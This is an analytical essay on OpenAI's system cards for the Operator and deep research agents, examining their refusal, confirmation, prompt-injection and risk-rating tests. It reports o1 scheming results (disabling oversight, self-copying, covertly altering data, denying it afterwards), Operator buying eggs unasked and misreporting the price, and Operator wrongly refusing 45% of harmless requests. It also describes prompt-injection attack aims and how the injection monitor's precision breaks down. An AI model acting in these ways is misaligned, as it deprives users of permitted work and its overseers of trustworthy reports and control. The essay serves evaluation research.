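# System cards for agent products built on fine-tuned models: Operator, deep research, ChatGPT agent and their successors

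## System cards, model variants and the difference between dispositions and safeguards

A system card is a public report by an AI developer on the safety testing of a model or product. Google calls its version a model card. An addendum is a short supplement that extends an earlier card to a new version of a model. A typical card describes how the developer trained the system, what its staff and outside "red teamers" (people the developer invites to try to make the system misbehave) found in testing, how the developer rates the system's dangerous capabilities, and which protections were in place at launch.

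Several system cards published since January 2025 cover AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps by operating software themselves. OpenAI's Operator uses a web browser on the user's behalf, and its deep research product searches the internet and analyses what it finds. Each runs on a variant, a model that OpenAI trained for the work starting from a more general parent model. A card for such a product may report similar-looking percentages from tests of the variant, older tests of the parent and tests of the protections around them, but these percentages measure different things. Someone about to give an agent a credit card will mostly want to know how the variant behaves on its own.

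### From parent model to variant

Operator's model is built on GPT-4o, which reads both text and images. *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes it as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning.

According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the training combined supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, training adjusts a model until it reproduces examples of the right behaviour. Here the examples included human trainers' demonstrations of how to solve tasks on a computer. This method gave the model the basic skills of reading a screen and clicking on the right spot. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without being shown what to do and receives a score, and training makes whatever led to a good score more likely. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning with the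 higher skills, such as reasoning, correcting errors and coping with unexpected events.

Reinforcement learning can also give a variant habits its developer didn't plan. The score used in training only approximates what the developer wants, and a model may learn to earn it some other way, which researchers call reward hacking. In the system card for its reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) mentioned in passing that it had seen an earlier version, o1-preview, do this on cybersecurity tasks.

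The finished Operator model works in a loop. It receives a screenshot and uses it, along with earlier screenshots and actions, to reason in writing about the next step. It then clicks, scrolls or types, and receives a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user. Deep research uses a different model. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that it is an early version of o3, a later reasoning model, that OpenAI optimised for web browsing.

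### What changes when a model can act

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it, so bad advice about a purchase does no damage until somebody follows it. An agent acts on its own output, so its mistakes can directly spend money or send an email to the wrong colleague.

OpenAI planned Operator's protections by sorting tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. In its example, a user asks for new shoes and the agent buys the wrong pair, so the user is annoyed and has to return them. OpenAI therefore required safeguards for purchases, such as an explicit confirmation. It considered stock trading too risky and barred the model from doing it at all.

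An agent also reads pages that strangers wrote, often while logged in to the user's accounts. In an attack called prompt injection, someone can plant instructions on such a page to make the agent do something else. A chatbot can also follow planted instructions, but without tools it can do little damage.

OpenAI summed up the dangers for Operator as three actors who might be "misaligned": the user, who may request something harmful; the website, which may be hostile; and the model. In the Operator card, a misaligned model is one that makes a harmful mistake, such as buying the wrong product. In the company's general safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published less than three months later, it is one that autonomously causes severe harm, and the warning signs include deception and scheming. The two meanings call for very different tests. If an agent misreads a shoe size, a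 confirmation request gives the user a fair chance of catching the mistake. The case is harder if the agent notices the size is sold out, orders another and reports success, because the agent itself writes the confirmation request. The user can still check the screen, but people use agents so that they don't have to.

### Capability, disposition and safeguard

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy size 42 running shoes for less than 100 euros. Capability determines whether the agent can find a shop, fill in the form and pay. Disposition, or propensity, is how the agent tends to behave, such as whether it asks before paying, and whether it describes the order truthfully afterwards or makes the result sound better than it was. A product safeguard is a protection outside the model, such as software around the agent that may block certain shops or pause the agent when the user walks away.

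Operator had both dispositions and safeguards to protect against harm. OpenAI trained the model to refuse many harmful tasks and to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects. The safeguards around the model were a list of blocked websites, a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites unless the user is watching, and a second model that stops the session when something suspicious appears on the screen.

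Capabilities, dispositions and safeguards each need a different kind of evidence. To measure the most a model can do, testers often use a version that rarely or never refuses (a helpful-only model) and give it the best tools they have. To assess disposition, they need to test the version customers will get, in situations where it has both the opportunity and the skill to behave well or badly. To test a safeguard such as the screen monitor, they show it attacks and harmless screens and count the misses and false alarms. These counts measure only the monitor, which can score perfectly even if the underlying model behaves badly.

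The distinction matters in practice because a model moved to another product keeps its dispositions but loses the original product's safeguards unless someone rebuilds them. In March 2025 OpenAI began offering the Operator model to selected developers through its API, the interface other companies use to build on its models. Developers could now run the model outside a browser and change its standing instructions, and OpenAI warned that both raised the risk. It carried over some of the safety checks and advised developers to isolate the agent from the rest of their systems.

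It also matters which version of a model the testers used. In the o1 card, OpenAI described the model in its dangerous-capability tests as "near-final". The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, collected posts by Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who said those tests had used an earlier checkpoint (a saved state from training) that followed instructions less well than the released o1. thezvi objected that the card presented the results as o1's when they did not describe the released model. That dispute concerned two checkpoints of one model. The objection applies with more force when a developer relies on a parent model's results for an agent variant, because the variant has gone through a whole extra course of training.

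All the OpenAI cards discussed here include risk ratings, which measure capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI scored models before and after the safety work done for launch ("pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation"). It would release a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was High or below. Operator and deep research came out under these rules. The version of April 2025 kept only High and Critical and tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said the lower two levels had played no operational role, an odd reason given that Medium had been the ceiling for release. High now means a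 capability that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI may release such a model once its safeguards reduce the risk enough (Fortune, 2025). Critical means a qualitatively new threat and requires safeguards during development as well. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026. OpenAI has continued to use the levels since then. It rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in September, according to its *Path to Astra*, and gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

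Neither version of the Preparedness Framework rates a model's disposition. The 2023 version put tests for deception in its persuasion category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the 2025 version, criticises the old text for giving alignment only one sentence. It finds the new text better organised but its ideas for safeguards against misalignment inadequate. In the 2025 version, a low rate of deception or scheming is one of several arguments OpenAI may use to show that a highly capable model is safe to deploy. A model below the High threshold does not need this argument, so an agent could stay below every threshold and still misreport what it bought.

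### Four kinds of test

Apart from the capability tests used to set the ratings, nearly every safety test in an agent's card is one of four kinds. The table shows how they apply to the shopping agent.

| Kind of test | What testers examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of disallowed content | The model | The user wants to order an illegal product. Does the agent decline? |
| Trained safety behaviour specific to agents | The model | The agent reaches the payment page. Does it ask first? A product review contains planted instructions. Does it ignore them? |
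| Unprompted misalignment | The model | The request is ordinary and the shop is honest. Does the agent cheat, exceed its instructions or hide what it did? |
| Product safeguard | The software around the model | A suspicious page appears. Does the monitor pause the session? |

Refusal tests for agents are almost the same as those for chatbots. They test harmful requests from the user, and the developer decides in advance which requests the model should refuse. Trained safety behaviours, such as confirming payments, are newer because chatbots don't make payments. For these too, the developer decides the correct response in advance and trains the model to give it.

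Only tests for unprompted misalignment examine what the model does when nobody is leading it to misbehave. A confirmation test may also use an innocent request, but its score only records whether the agent paused before an action on the developer's list. An agent that asked before every purchase but lied each time about what was in the basket would get a perfect score.

Ordinary errors can be hard to distinguish from deception. An agent that buys the wrong shoes because it misread the page has a reliability problem. If its reasoning shows that it knew the shoes were wrong and it said nothing, that is deception. The receipt can be the same in both cases, so testers usually need the model's written reasoning or a test in which an honest mistake is unlikely.

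### An early test for deception: the o1 card

Tests for unprompted misalignment already existed when OpenAI launched Operator. The o1 card of 5 December 2024, seven weeks earlier, contained two.

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception, ran the better known of them. Its subject was scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. OpenAI describes the set-up as follows. The model received a task to carry out on its own in a command-line environment, with an instruction from the developer to pursue a particular goal strongly. While working, it came across unambiguous evidence that this goal conflicted with what the developer or user really wanted. It could then adopt the intended goal, carry on openly with its own, or carry on in secret. Apollo also ran o1 with a goal but without the instruction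 to pursue it strongly. These are the rates at which each model took a covert step:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1, without the strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to deactivate oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Tried to copy itself elsewhere | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Covertly manipulated data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

When Apollo later questioned o1 about its actions, o1 denied them or made up an explanation in 99% of the data-manipulation cases, and in 95% of those without the strong instruction. In 37% of scenarios in another test, o1 followed the developer's goals when it believed it was being evaluated and its own goals when it believed it was deployed with little oversight.

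Apollo built the scenarios so that scheming would be the best strategy, and OpenAI noted that they do not necessarily resemble ordinary use. An instruction to pursue a goal strongly also encourages scheming, even though nobody told the model to deceive. The last column is the fairest measure of unprompted behaviour. The rates there are much lower, though 6% for quietly altering a user's data is not negligible. Apollo could not read o1's actual chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and had to rely on short summaries that it got the model to produce. Apollo thought catastrophic outcomes were unlikely because o1 did not seem capable enough as an agent, but added that it could not settle this directly with its tests. It advised monitoring the chain of thought for scheming when models work as agents in high-stakes settings.

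OpenAI ran the other test itself. It prompted GPT-4o to look for deception in the tested model's chains of thought and answers to about 100,000 synthetic ChatGPT prompts. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the responses. In about half of the flagged cases, the tested model had withheld information because of a policy it had imagined. In roughly another quarter, it had made something up, typically a reference to an article or book, and its reasoning contained evidence that it knew. OpenAI found no case in which the model intentionally deceived a user for any reason other than satisfying the request.

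That is reassuring up to a point. The responses came from o1-preview, although the card reports the rate as o1's. The monitor was right 92% of the time on a small validation set. If it had wrongly flagged even 1% of honest answers, the reported rate would have been far above 0.17%, so its errors were probably mostly missed deceptions, and the true rate may be higher.

OpenAI reported both results outside the chapter that set o1's risk ratings. OpenAI and Apollo later tested for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, and found problems in o3 and in models from Google and Anthropic. In November 2026, Apollo and three other outside groups began assessments from inside OpenAI, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

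The most important part of Apollo's results for Operator is the column of zeros for GPT-4o. OpenAI built Operator's model by training GPT-4o to reason through reinforcement learning, the method it also used for o1. Predicting from the table whether Operator's model would behave like GPT-4o or like o1 was impossible, and someone would have had to run the test on it to find out.

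## Operator on GPT-4o: the system card of January 2025

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 and published its system card the same day. The card covers refusals, mistakes, confirmations, planted instructions and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did not report running Apollo's test, or anything like it, on the model. Some of the card's figures describe the model that customers received, and others describe an earlier version without the safety training. Two of the four risk ratings come from GPT-4o. At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could use Operator. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality* noted that rival agents from Anthropic and Google were also still limited to small groups.

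### The Computer-Using Agent model

OpenAI calls the model behind Operator the Computer-Using Agent, or CUA. It trained GPT-4o into this model through supervised and reinforcement learning, using public data, mostly standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls, as well as the trainers' demonstrations. OpenAI does not say in the card which tasks it used for the reinforcement learning or how it scored them, so readers cannot judge what shortcuts the scoring might have rewarded.

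The model works from the raw pixels of a screenshot and acts through a virtual mouse and keyboard. To press "Buy", it has to locate the button in the image and click there. It can therefore use almost any site that a person can, with no special connection to it. But it also has to read most of the words and numbers it needs from an image, and misreading them lowered several of its test results.

OpenAI published three benchmark scores. The model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, which involve a full operating system, compared with 72.4% for people and 22.0% for the best earlier system. It scored 58.1% on WebArena, a set of imitation shops, forums and similar sites, where people score 78.2%. On WebVoyager, whose tasks are mostly simple and use live websites, it scored 87%. Small changes to a prompt could greatly affect the model's success rate. It found a suitable London concert hall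 in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and a hint about the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 without them.

In an OSWorld prompt that OpenAI published with these results, the user gives the model full authority to act and asks it not to request confirmation. That makes sense for measuring capability, since nobody is there to answer, but it also means the model was told to drop one of the main safety behaviors OpenAI had trained into it.

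### Misaligned users, models and websites

OpenAI's own staff first looked for risks in a model with no protections, and stood ready to step in before it did any damage. OpenAI then added some protections and invited outside red teamers in twenty countries to get around them. Because Operator acts on the live internet, OpenAI told the red teamers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, and for some attacks the red teamers built mock websites and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might miss the worst cases.

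The card applies the label "misaligned" to the user, the website and the model. Dentosal, a poster on the forum LessWrong, thought the label made sense for the first two but asked why it should apply to a model that merely "makes a harmful mistake". OpenAI even treats prompt injection as a kind of model mistake, because the model wrongly follows instructions it should not trust. The card thus describes the model as making mistakes or being fooled, never as understanding the task and knowingly doing something else, and OpenAI chose its tests accordingly.

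### Refusals

OpenAI ran most of its refusal tests on both Operator's model and the latest GPT-4o. The results are the card's best evidence of how much Operator's model differed from the GPT-4o model it was built on.

| Test | Operator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to standard harmful requests | 100% | 100% |
| Safe responses to harder harmful requests | 92% | 80% |
| Safe responses to jailbreaks found in real ChatGPT use | 100% | 97% |
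| StrongREJECT score (higher is safer) | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Harmless requests that the model did not refuse | 55% | 90% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's refusals. StrongREJECT is an academic jailbreak benchmark, and the score here is based only on the most effective 10% of techniques for each request.

The last row shows that Operator's model wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests, against 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the model very cautious for the first release. That caution probably explains some of the improvement in the other rows, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all of them.

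The change was also uneven. Among the harder requests, Operator did much better than GPT-4o on violent wrongdoing (89% against 67%) but worse on sexually exploitative content (70% against 77%). A model that refuses far more often overall should not get worse in any harmful category, and OpenAI does not explain why this one did.

OpenAI built a separate test set for harms specific to agents, such as buying illegal goods, with the harmful request placed either at the start of a conversation or partway through. The model refused 97% of these tasks. OpenAI did not run this test on GPT-4o, and the January card does not report how often the model refused harmless agent tasks. The May addendum for Operator's next model (OpenAI, 2025) puts that rate at 30%. The addendum also lists the January model's StrongREJECT score as 0.37, probably by mistake, since that is GPT-4o's score in the table above.

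### Mistakes and confirmations

To see how often the model got ordinary work wrong, OpenAI gave it 100 tasks of the kind it expected from customers, such as shopping and managing email. This was the model before any mitigations. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have undone 8 of them within a few minutes. The other 5 were harder to reverse or potentially severe:

- an email to the wrong person
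- two cases of removing email labels in bulk by mistake
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food order

All five errors look unintentional, but OpenAI reported only their outcomes. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, so OpenAI could have checked, for instance, whether that reasoning included any sign that the reminder's date was wrong. The card does not mention any such check.

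OpenAI's main remedy was to have the model ask the user for confirmation before risky actions. On 607 tasks from 20 categories of such actions, the finished model had an average confirmation recall of 92%, meaning it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. The large number of tasks makes this figure fairly reliable for those categories. But OpenAI did not report how often the model asked needlessly. A model that asked before every click would have perfect recall, but its users would soon stop reading the questions.

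OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. A 90% reduction would lower the rate of serious errors from 5 in 100 tasks to one in 200. At that rate, someone who gave Operator ten tasks a week would experience two or three serious errors a year.

But 5 errors is a very small count. With a sample of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. After a 90% reduction, the range is from one serious error in about 600 tasks to one in about 90. The same customer could expect between slightly less than one and almost six serious errors a year.

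This calculation also treats the 90% as exact, but OpenAI does not show how it got that figure. It can't have come from counting the serious errors that remained, since removing 90% of 5 errors would leave half an error. The figure is close to the 92% recall, so OpenAI may have assumed that users notice the problem every time the model asks for confirmation. If they noticed only half the time, confirmations would prevent 46% of the errors and leave 2.7 serious ones per 100 tasks.

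To protect against mistakes, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. The model refused in 94% of cases on a synthetic test set. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent hands the browser to the user for passwords and payment details, and takes no screenshots while the user types them. On sensitive sites such as email and financial services, watch mode pauses the agent when the user stops watching. OpenAI published no test results for watch mode or the handover.

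An early customer, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey A. Fowler, found a gap in these protections. In his account, reprinted by the NZ Herald, he logged Operator in to his grocery services, where his credit cards were on file, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and walked away from the computer. Operator bought a dozen eggs on Instacart without asking. They cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, the sum given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator had already seen eggs for $5.99 on another site, though with a minimum order of $20. After the purchase, it told Fowler that the total was $19.68, likely because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

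OpenAI told Fowler that it was looking into why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and that it would make the requirements stricter. One missed confirmation is no surprise when recall is 92%. But Operator also exceeded the request and misreported the price on this errand, and the system card has no score for either failure. Watch mode didn't help because Instacart was evidently not on the list of sensitive sites, even though an agent there could spend money from a saved payment card.

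### Prompt injection: the model

OpenAI tested resistance to prompt injection on 31 scenarios that had worked on older versions of the model. Without mitigations, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Standing instructions to be careful reduced this to 47%, and the final model, with its additional training, was susceptible in 23%, or about 7 scenarios.

The 23% figure is hard to translate into a customer's risk. OpenAI selected attacks that had already succeeded, so they were probably harder to resist than the average planted instruction. But developers usually fix the attacks they know about, so new attacks could succeed more often. OpenAI did not say whether it had used these scenarios, or similar ones, in training.

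OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which its monitor caught. OpenAI wrote in the model's announcement that CUA had recognised all but one of the injections from an early internal red-teaming session. Someone who read only the announcement would think the model nearly immune to injections.

In the card's example of a successful defence, a planted email told Operator to complete a survey. Operator presented the survey as the user's own request and asked whether to go ahead. OpenAI reasonably counts this as a mitigated attack, because nothing happened without approval. But Operator gave no warning, and a user in a hurry could easily have said yes.

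### Prompt injection: the monitor

OpenAI reported that the second model, which monitors the screen, caught 76 of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions (99% recall) and that 90% of its alarms in the test were correct. Operator had not followed the one injection that the monitor missed. The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, about one in 300.

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and they are surely much rarer in ordinary browsing than in a test set. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, then in a million screens the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 3,400 false alarms, so only 3% of its warnings would be real. OpenAI deliberately favoured recall, and a user can dismiss a false alarm with little more than a click. But people who have seen thirty false warnings may well dismiss the real one too.

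After testers discovered new attacks in one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% within a day. An advantage of a separate monitor is that OpenAI can fix it quickly without retraining the agent. For attacks OpenAI hasn't seen yet, though, 79% may be the better estimate of its recall.

OpenAI reported no success rate for attacks against the model and monitor together. Multiplying the model's 23% by the monitor's 1% gives about one attack in 400, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how many get through. The two figures come from different sets of attacks, and an injection subtle enough to fool the model may be more likely to fool the monitor as well.

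### Inherited and retested risk ratings

OpenAI rated Operator in four categories under the Preparedness Framework of the time. It argued that the only new dangerous capability was browsing by sight with a keyboard and cursor, and that this could plausibly affect just two of its evaluations, one on biological threats and one on autonomy. It adapted both and ran them on the model before mitigation. Operator inherited GPT-4o's ratings of Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity.

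OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the tests behind the inherited ratings. For persuasion, OpenAI measured how much articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than professional writers overall but beat them in 3 of 12 comparisons, which was just enough for a Medium rating. Training the model to use websites seems unlikely to change its persuasiveness much.

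The cybersecurity rating is more doubtful. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 challenges from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each, and it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. OpenAI attributed this partly to GPT-4o often failing to change strategy when its first idea did not work. It credits reinforcement learning with giving Operator the ability to adapt to unexpected events, which is close to what GPT-4o lacked. But Operator's model was clumsy at typing commands and editing code, which such challenges require, so the Low rating was probably still correct. This is an inference, and OpenAI could have tested the model's performance directly.

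A LessWrong post, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, mentioned reports that OpenAI had rushed its evaluations of GPT-4o, and criticized the fact that outside testers had not assessed the model before its release.

The new biological test measured whether Operator could help automate laboratory or design work by using outside tools and suppliers. Operator succeeded in 1% of attempts, and OpenAI rated it Low. OpenAI also published results for three "representative" tasks, in which Operator succeeded in 2, 0 and 10 of 10 attempts. That is 40% across the three, so they can hardly be representative of the success rate. If they belong to the set and every task had ten attempts, the set would need more than 80 tasks for the total to round to 1%. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks there were.

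For autonomy, OpenAI tested whether the model could acquire resources and run software without help. There were three main tasks, plus smaller ones that mostly covered individual steps of these. Each had ten attempts of up to 400 actions, and OpenAI repeated them with more detailed prompts that worked around the model's known weaknesses. These are the main tasks and some of the smaller ones:

| Task | Operator | Operator, detailed prompts | GPT-4o |
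|---|---|---|---|
| Main: run a paid gateway to OpenAI's models | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Main: rent a cloud server | 60% | 80% | not available |
| Main: install and run a language model | 0% | 0% | not available |
| Step: run the gateway with the access key supplied | 20% | 80% | 18% |
| Step: find an access key on the computer | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Step: create a Bitcoin wallet | 10% | 30% | 86% |
| Step: load a software package and start a server | 0% | 90% | not available |

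Operator would have had to succeed more than 10% of the time on all three main tasks to be rated above Low, so its 80% success rate at renting a server did not change its rating.

Reading errors lowered the scores in both evaluations. The model had particular trouble with strings that look random, such as access keys, wallet addresses and genetic sequences, because it couldn't use context to guess a character. In one biological task it reached the right page in all ten attempts, then failed every time because it misread or miscounted the characters. A model that reads 99% of characters correctly will get a 60-character string entirely right only about 55% of the time, and one that reads 95% correctly will do so less than 5% of the time.

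Copying and pasting would have avoided many of these errors, but the model almost always read the text from the screen instead. OpenAI knew the remedy, since it advised the model in the OSWorld prompt mentioned earlier to copy and paste if typos were a concern. Similar hints may explain some of the large jumps in the middle column. The model also made typing errors when editing code in text editors and used up its remaining steps trying to fix them.

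The Low ratings therefore apply to a model that read the screen poorly, and they give little evidence of what it could do if it read better or could enter commands directly. OpenAI told Fowler that it was already working on Operator's "perception". In the announcement, OpenAI concluded that the tests had shown no risk beyond GPT-4o's. Most of the table supports this, since GPT-4o did better on several steps. But OpenAI had no GPT-4o result for renting a server, which, of the main tasks, depends most on the new capability, browsing.

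### The tests by kind

| Kind of test | Tests in the Operator card | What OpenAI tested |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of disallowed content | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, illegal tasks for an agent | Operator's model, with GPT-4o alongside for the chat tests |
| Trained safety behaviour specific to agents | Confirmations, refusal of high-stakes tasks, resistance to prompt injection | Operator's model with its safety training |
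| Unprompted misalignment | None | – |
| Product safeguard | Prompt-injection monitor | The monitor alone |

The count of mistakes in 100 ordinary tasks comes closest to filling the empty row. The requests were innocent and nobody was attacking the model, which are the right conditions for seeing what it does unprompted. But OpenAI counted only errors that caused a nuisance, so it may have missed false claims to have finished a task and unrequested actions that did no visible harm. OpenAI also ran the test on the version without mitigations, so there is no comparable error count for the model that customers used.

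After GPT-4o's launch, Apollo tested it for the skills that scheming requires, such as reasoning about itself and about what others believe. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. OpenAI does not repeat this in the Operator card, and it would have been weak evidence about Operator. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about other people's beliefs but poor at using such reasoning when it had to act as an agent, and OpenAI then trained Operator's model to act as one.

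## Deep research: the system card of February 2025

Deep research takes a question, searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025, ten days after Operator. It reads web pages and uploaded files and can run Python code for calculations and graphs, but it doesn't buy anything or send messages. When it fails, the damage is mostly a wrong report or a leak of private information.

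Deep research uses an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI did not publish a system card for o3 until April 2025. For Operator, OpenAI had taken two of the four risk ratings from GPT-4o. No published ratings existed for o3, and OpenAI tested deep research's own model in all four categories and rated it Medium in each.

### Launch before documentation

OpenAI first offered deep research to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 and could run up to 100 queries each month. The launch page, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), had benchmark scores and a short list of limitations but no safety results. In *We're in Deep Research*, the blogger thezvi complained that there was no system card, no account of red teaming and no explanation for either omission. He thought the launch went against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments, under which AI companies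 promised to publish safety information about significant new models. OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, two days before the launch.

The post also quotes Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who asked whether OpenAI had run only automated tests so far and whether it would withdraw the product if later tests showed a High risk. A commenter under the LessWrong post *OpenAI releases deep research agent* was surprised to see no preparedness results for a product that used o3. A Change.org petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, asked why the documentation should wait when customers already had the product.

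OpenAI replied the day after the launch with a note on the same page, saying that it had tested the early version of o3, rated it Medium, and would publish a card when it opened deep research to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. According to thezvi, OpenAI held that it must test a model before any release but need publish the results only when the model reaches Plus, free or API users. He rejected the distinction because anyone could pay the $200. He had some sympathy for OpenAI, since the product was slow, limited and probably mostly harmless, but he worried about what the company would do when the pressure and stakes were higher.

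As promised, OpenAI published the card on 25 February, the same day it opened deep research to Plus users. A small release limits the total harm from misuse, but it does not protect individual Pro subscribers, who for 23 days had no way of knowing how often a planted instruction could change a report. OpenAI writes in the card that it used the time before the wider release for more human and automated testing of some risks. It does not date the individual tests, so readers can't tell which results existed on 2 February.

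### Training a model to find answers

OpenAI trained the deep research model through reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. Some tasks had a known correct answer, while open-ended ones came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. A reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric. Through this training, the model learned to search, click, scroll, read files, use Python and combine information from many websites into one report.

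OpenAI does not describe in the card what the grader was given or how it scored admissions of uncertainty. If the grader was given only the final response, an answer copied from a forum received as much reward as one worked out from original documents, and a lucky guess received more than "I don't know".

For safety training, OpenAI reused data from o1 and added new data specific to browsing. It then tested a post-mitigation version of the model, which it launched, and a pre-mitigation version, which it kept for research. The pre-mitigation version lacks the additional safety training and also went through a different post-training procedure, so differences between the two versions are not due to the safety training alone.

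This is clearer than the o1 card. In December 2024, thezvi asked OpenAI which parts of that card described the released o1, but he received no substantive reply before he published. OpenAI does warn that deep research's performance in use may vary with the final parameters and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

The card compares deep research with GPT-4o, o1 and smaller reasoning models in its safety tables, but never with o3, its parent model. A difference between deep research and o1 could therefore come from o3's own training, the browsing training or the safety training, and readers cannot separate their effects using the results.

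### Planted instructions and personal data

OpenAI built a new test for prompt injection. It covers five things an attacker might want, with one set of examples in text and another that was multimodal, meaning it included images. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Attacker's aim | Text, pre-mitigation | Text, post-mitigation | Multimodal, pre-mitigation | Multimodal, post-mitigation |
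|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a phrase such as "hacked" | 4.04% | 0% | 9.38% | 0% |
| Answer with a phrase such as "access granted" | 3.13% | 0% | 10.71% | 0% |
| Put a random location in the answer | 3.50% | 0.51% | 18.52% | 2.63% |
| Advertise a website in the answer | 3.05% | 0% | 5.41% | 0% |
| Carry out an irrelevant translation | 1.51% | 0% | 13.51% | 0% |

Each text figure is based on about 200 examples, but each multimodal figure is based on only 27 to 39. The fall from 18.52% to 2.63%, for example, represents a change from 5 successes in 27 attempts to 1 in 38. In total, the multimodal attacks succeeded 18 times in 161 attempts before mitigation and once in 181 after it, a clear improvement. The individual zeros are less certain, because zero successes in 32 attempts is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%.

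Deep research resisted about 97% of the text attacks even before mitigation, which suggests that its test was much easier than Operator's. That may be why the rates above look far better than Operator's 23%. OpenAI expects some real attacks to be more advanced than the ones it used.

All five aims concern what appears in the final answer. OpenAI also warns in the card that planted instructions could make the model send private information to an attacker, such as a password-like API key that the user had pasted into a question. It reports no success rate for this kind of attack. Its main protection is a product safeguard that prevents deep research from constructing web addresses or visiting arbitrary ones, which blocks one way of sending data to an attacker. The Python tool also has no internet connection.

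OpenAI did not rely on these protections when one of its capability tests used the company's internal code. It ran that test only with browsing switched off, because it was concerned about the code leaking onto the internet. Leaks have become a more pressing concern since February 2026, when OpenAI announced that users could connect deep research to other apps. It also let them restrict searches to sites they trust.

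Deep research could threaten privacy even without an attacker, since it can assemble scattered facts into a profile of a private person. One red teamer used it to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI updated its rules on personal data, trained the model on them and added a blocklist. Compliance with the rules rose from 0.69 to 0.96 on 55 examples written by OpenAI staff, and from 0.78 to 0.98 on 200 synthetic examples.

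OpenAI labels the lower scores "rails free" without explaining the term, though everywhere else in the card it writes "pre-mitigation". If the "rails" include the blocklist, part of the improvement comes from the software around the model, and the model on its own would score somewhere between the two.

### Refusals

On harmful requests, deep research behaved roughly like the other reasoning models. A dash means that OpenAI gave no figure.

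| Test | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o1 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to standard harmful requests | 98% | – | 99% | 97% |
| Safe responses to harder harmful requests | 80% | 91% | – | 89% |
| Safe responses to StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 89% | – | 99% | 93% |
| Safe responses to the hardest attacks on o3-mini | 47% | 24% | 62% | 50% |
| Safe responses to requests for risky advice | 40% | 61% | 68% | 67% |
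| Harmless requests that the model did not refuse | 71% | – | 79% | 86% |

Deep research scored below o1 on all four safety tests that include both models, although OpenAI had reused o1's safety data to train it. Two of the gaps are tiny, but the two on jailbreaks are large enough to matter. Deep research also refused fewer harmless requests than o1, so it was somewhat more willing to comply overall. Operator's model, by contrast, was much more cautious than GPT-4o.

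The risky-advice test also shows that a safety score depends on how the answers are judged. When red teamers ranked answers from both models side by side, they judged o3-mini safer about 55% of the time. When OpenAI turned the same conversations into an automated test, deep research scored higher, with 67% against o3-mini's 61%.

### Unfounded claims

Outside red teamers noticed cases in which the model's chain of thought "showed hallucination about access to specific external tools or native capabilities", meaning that the model reasoned as if it had tools or abilities it lacked. OpenAI gives this one sentence, with no count or example. It would matter a great deal whether the model then lied to the user about having used the tool.

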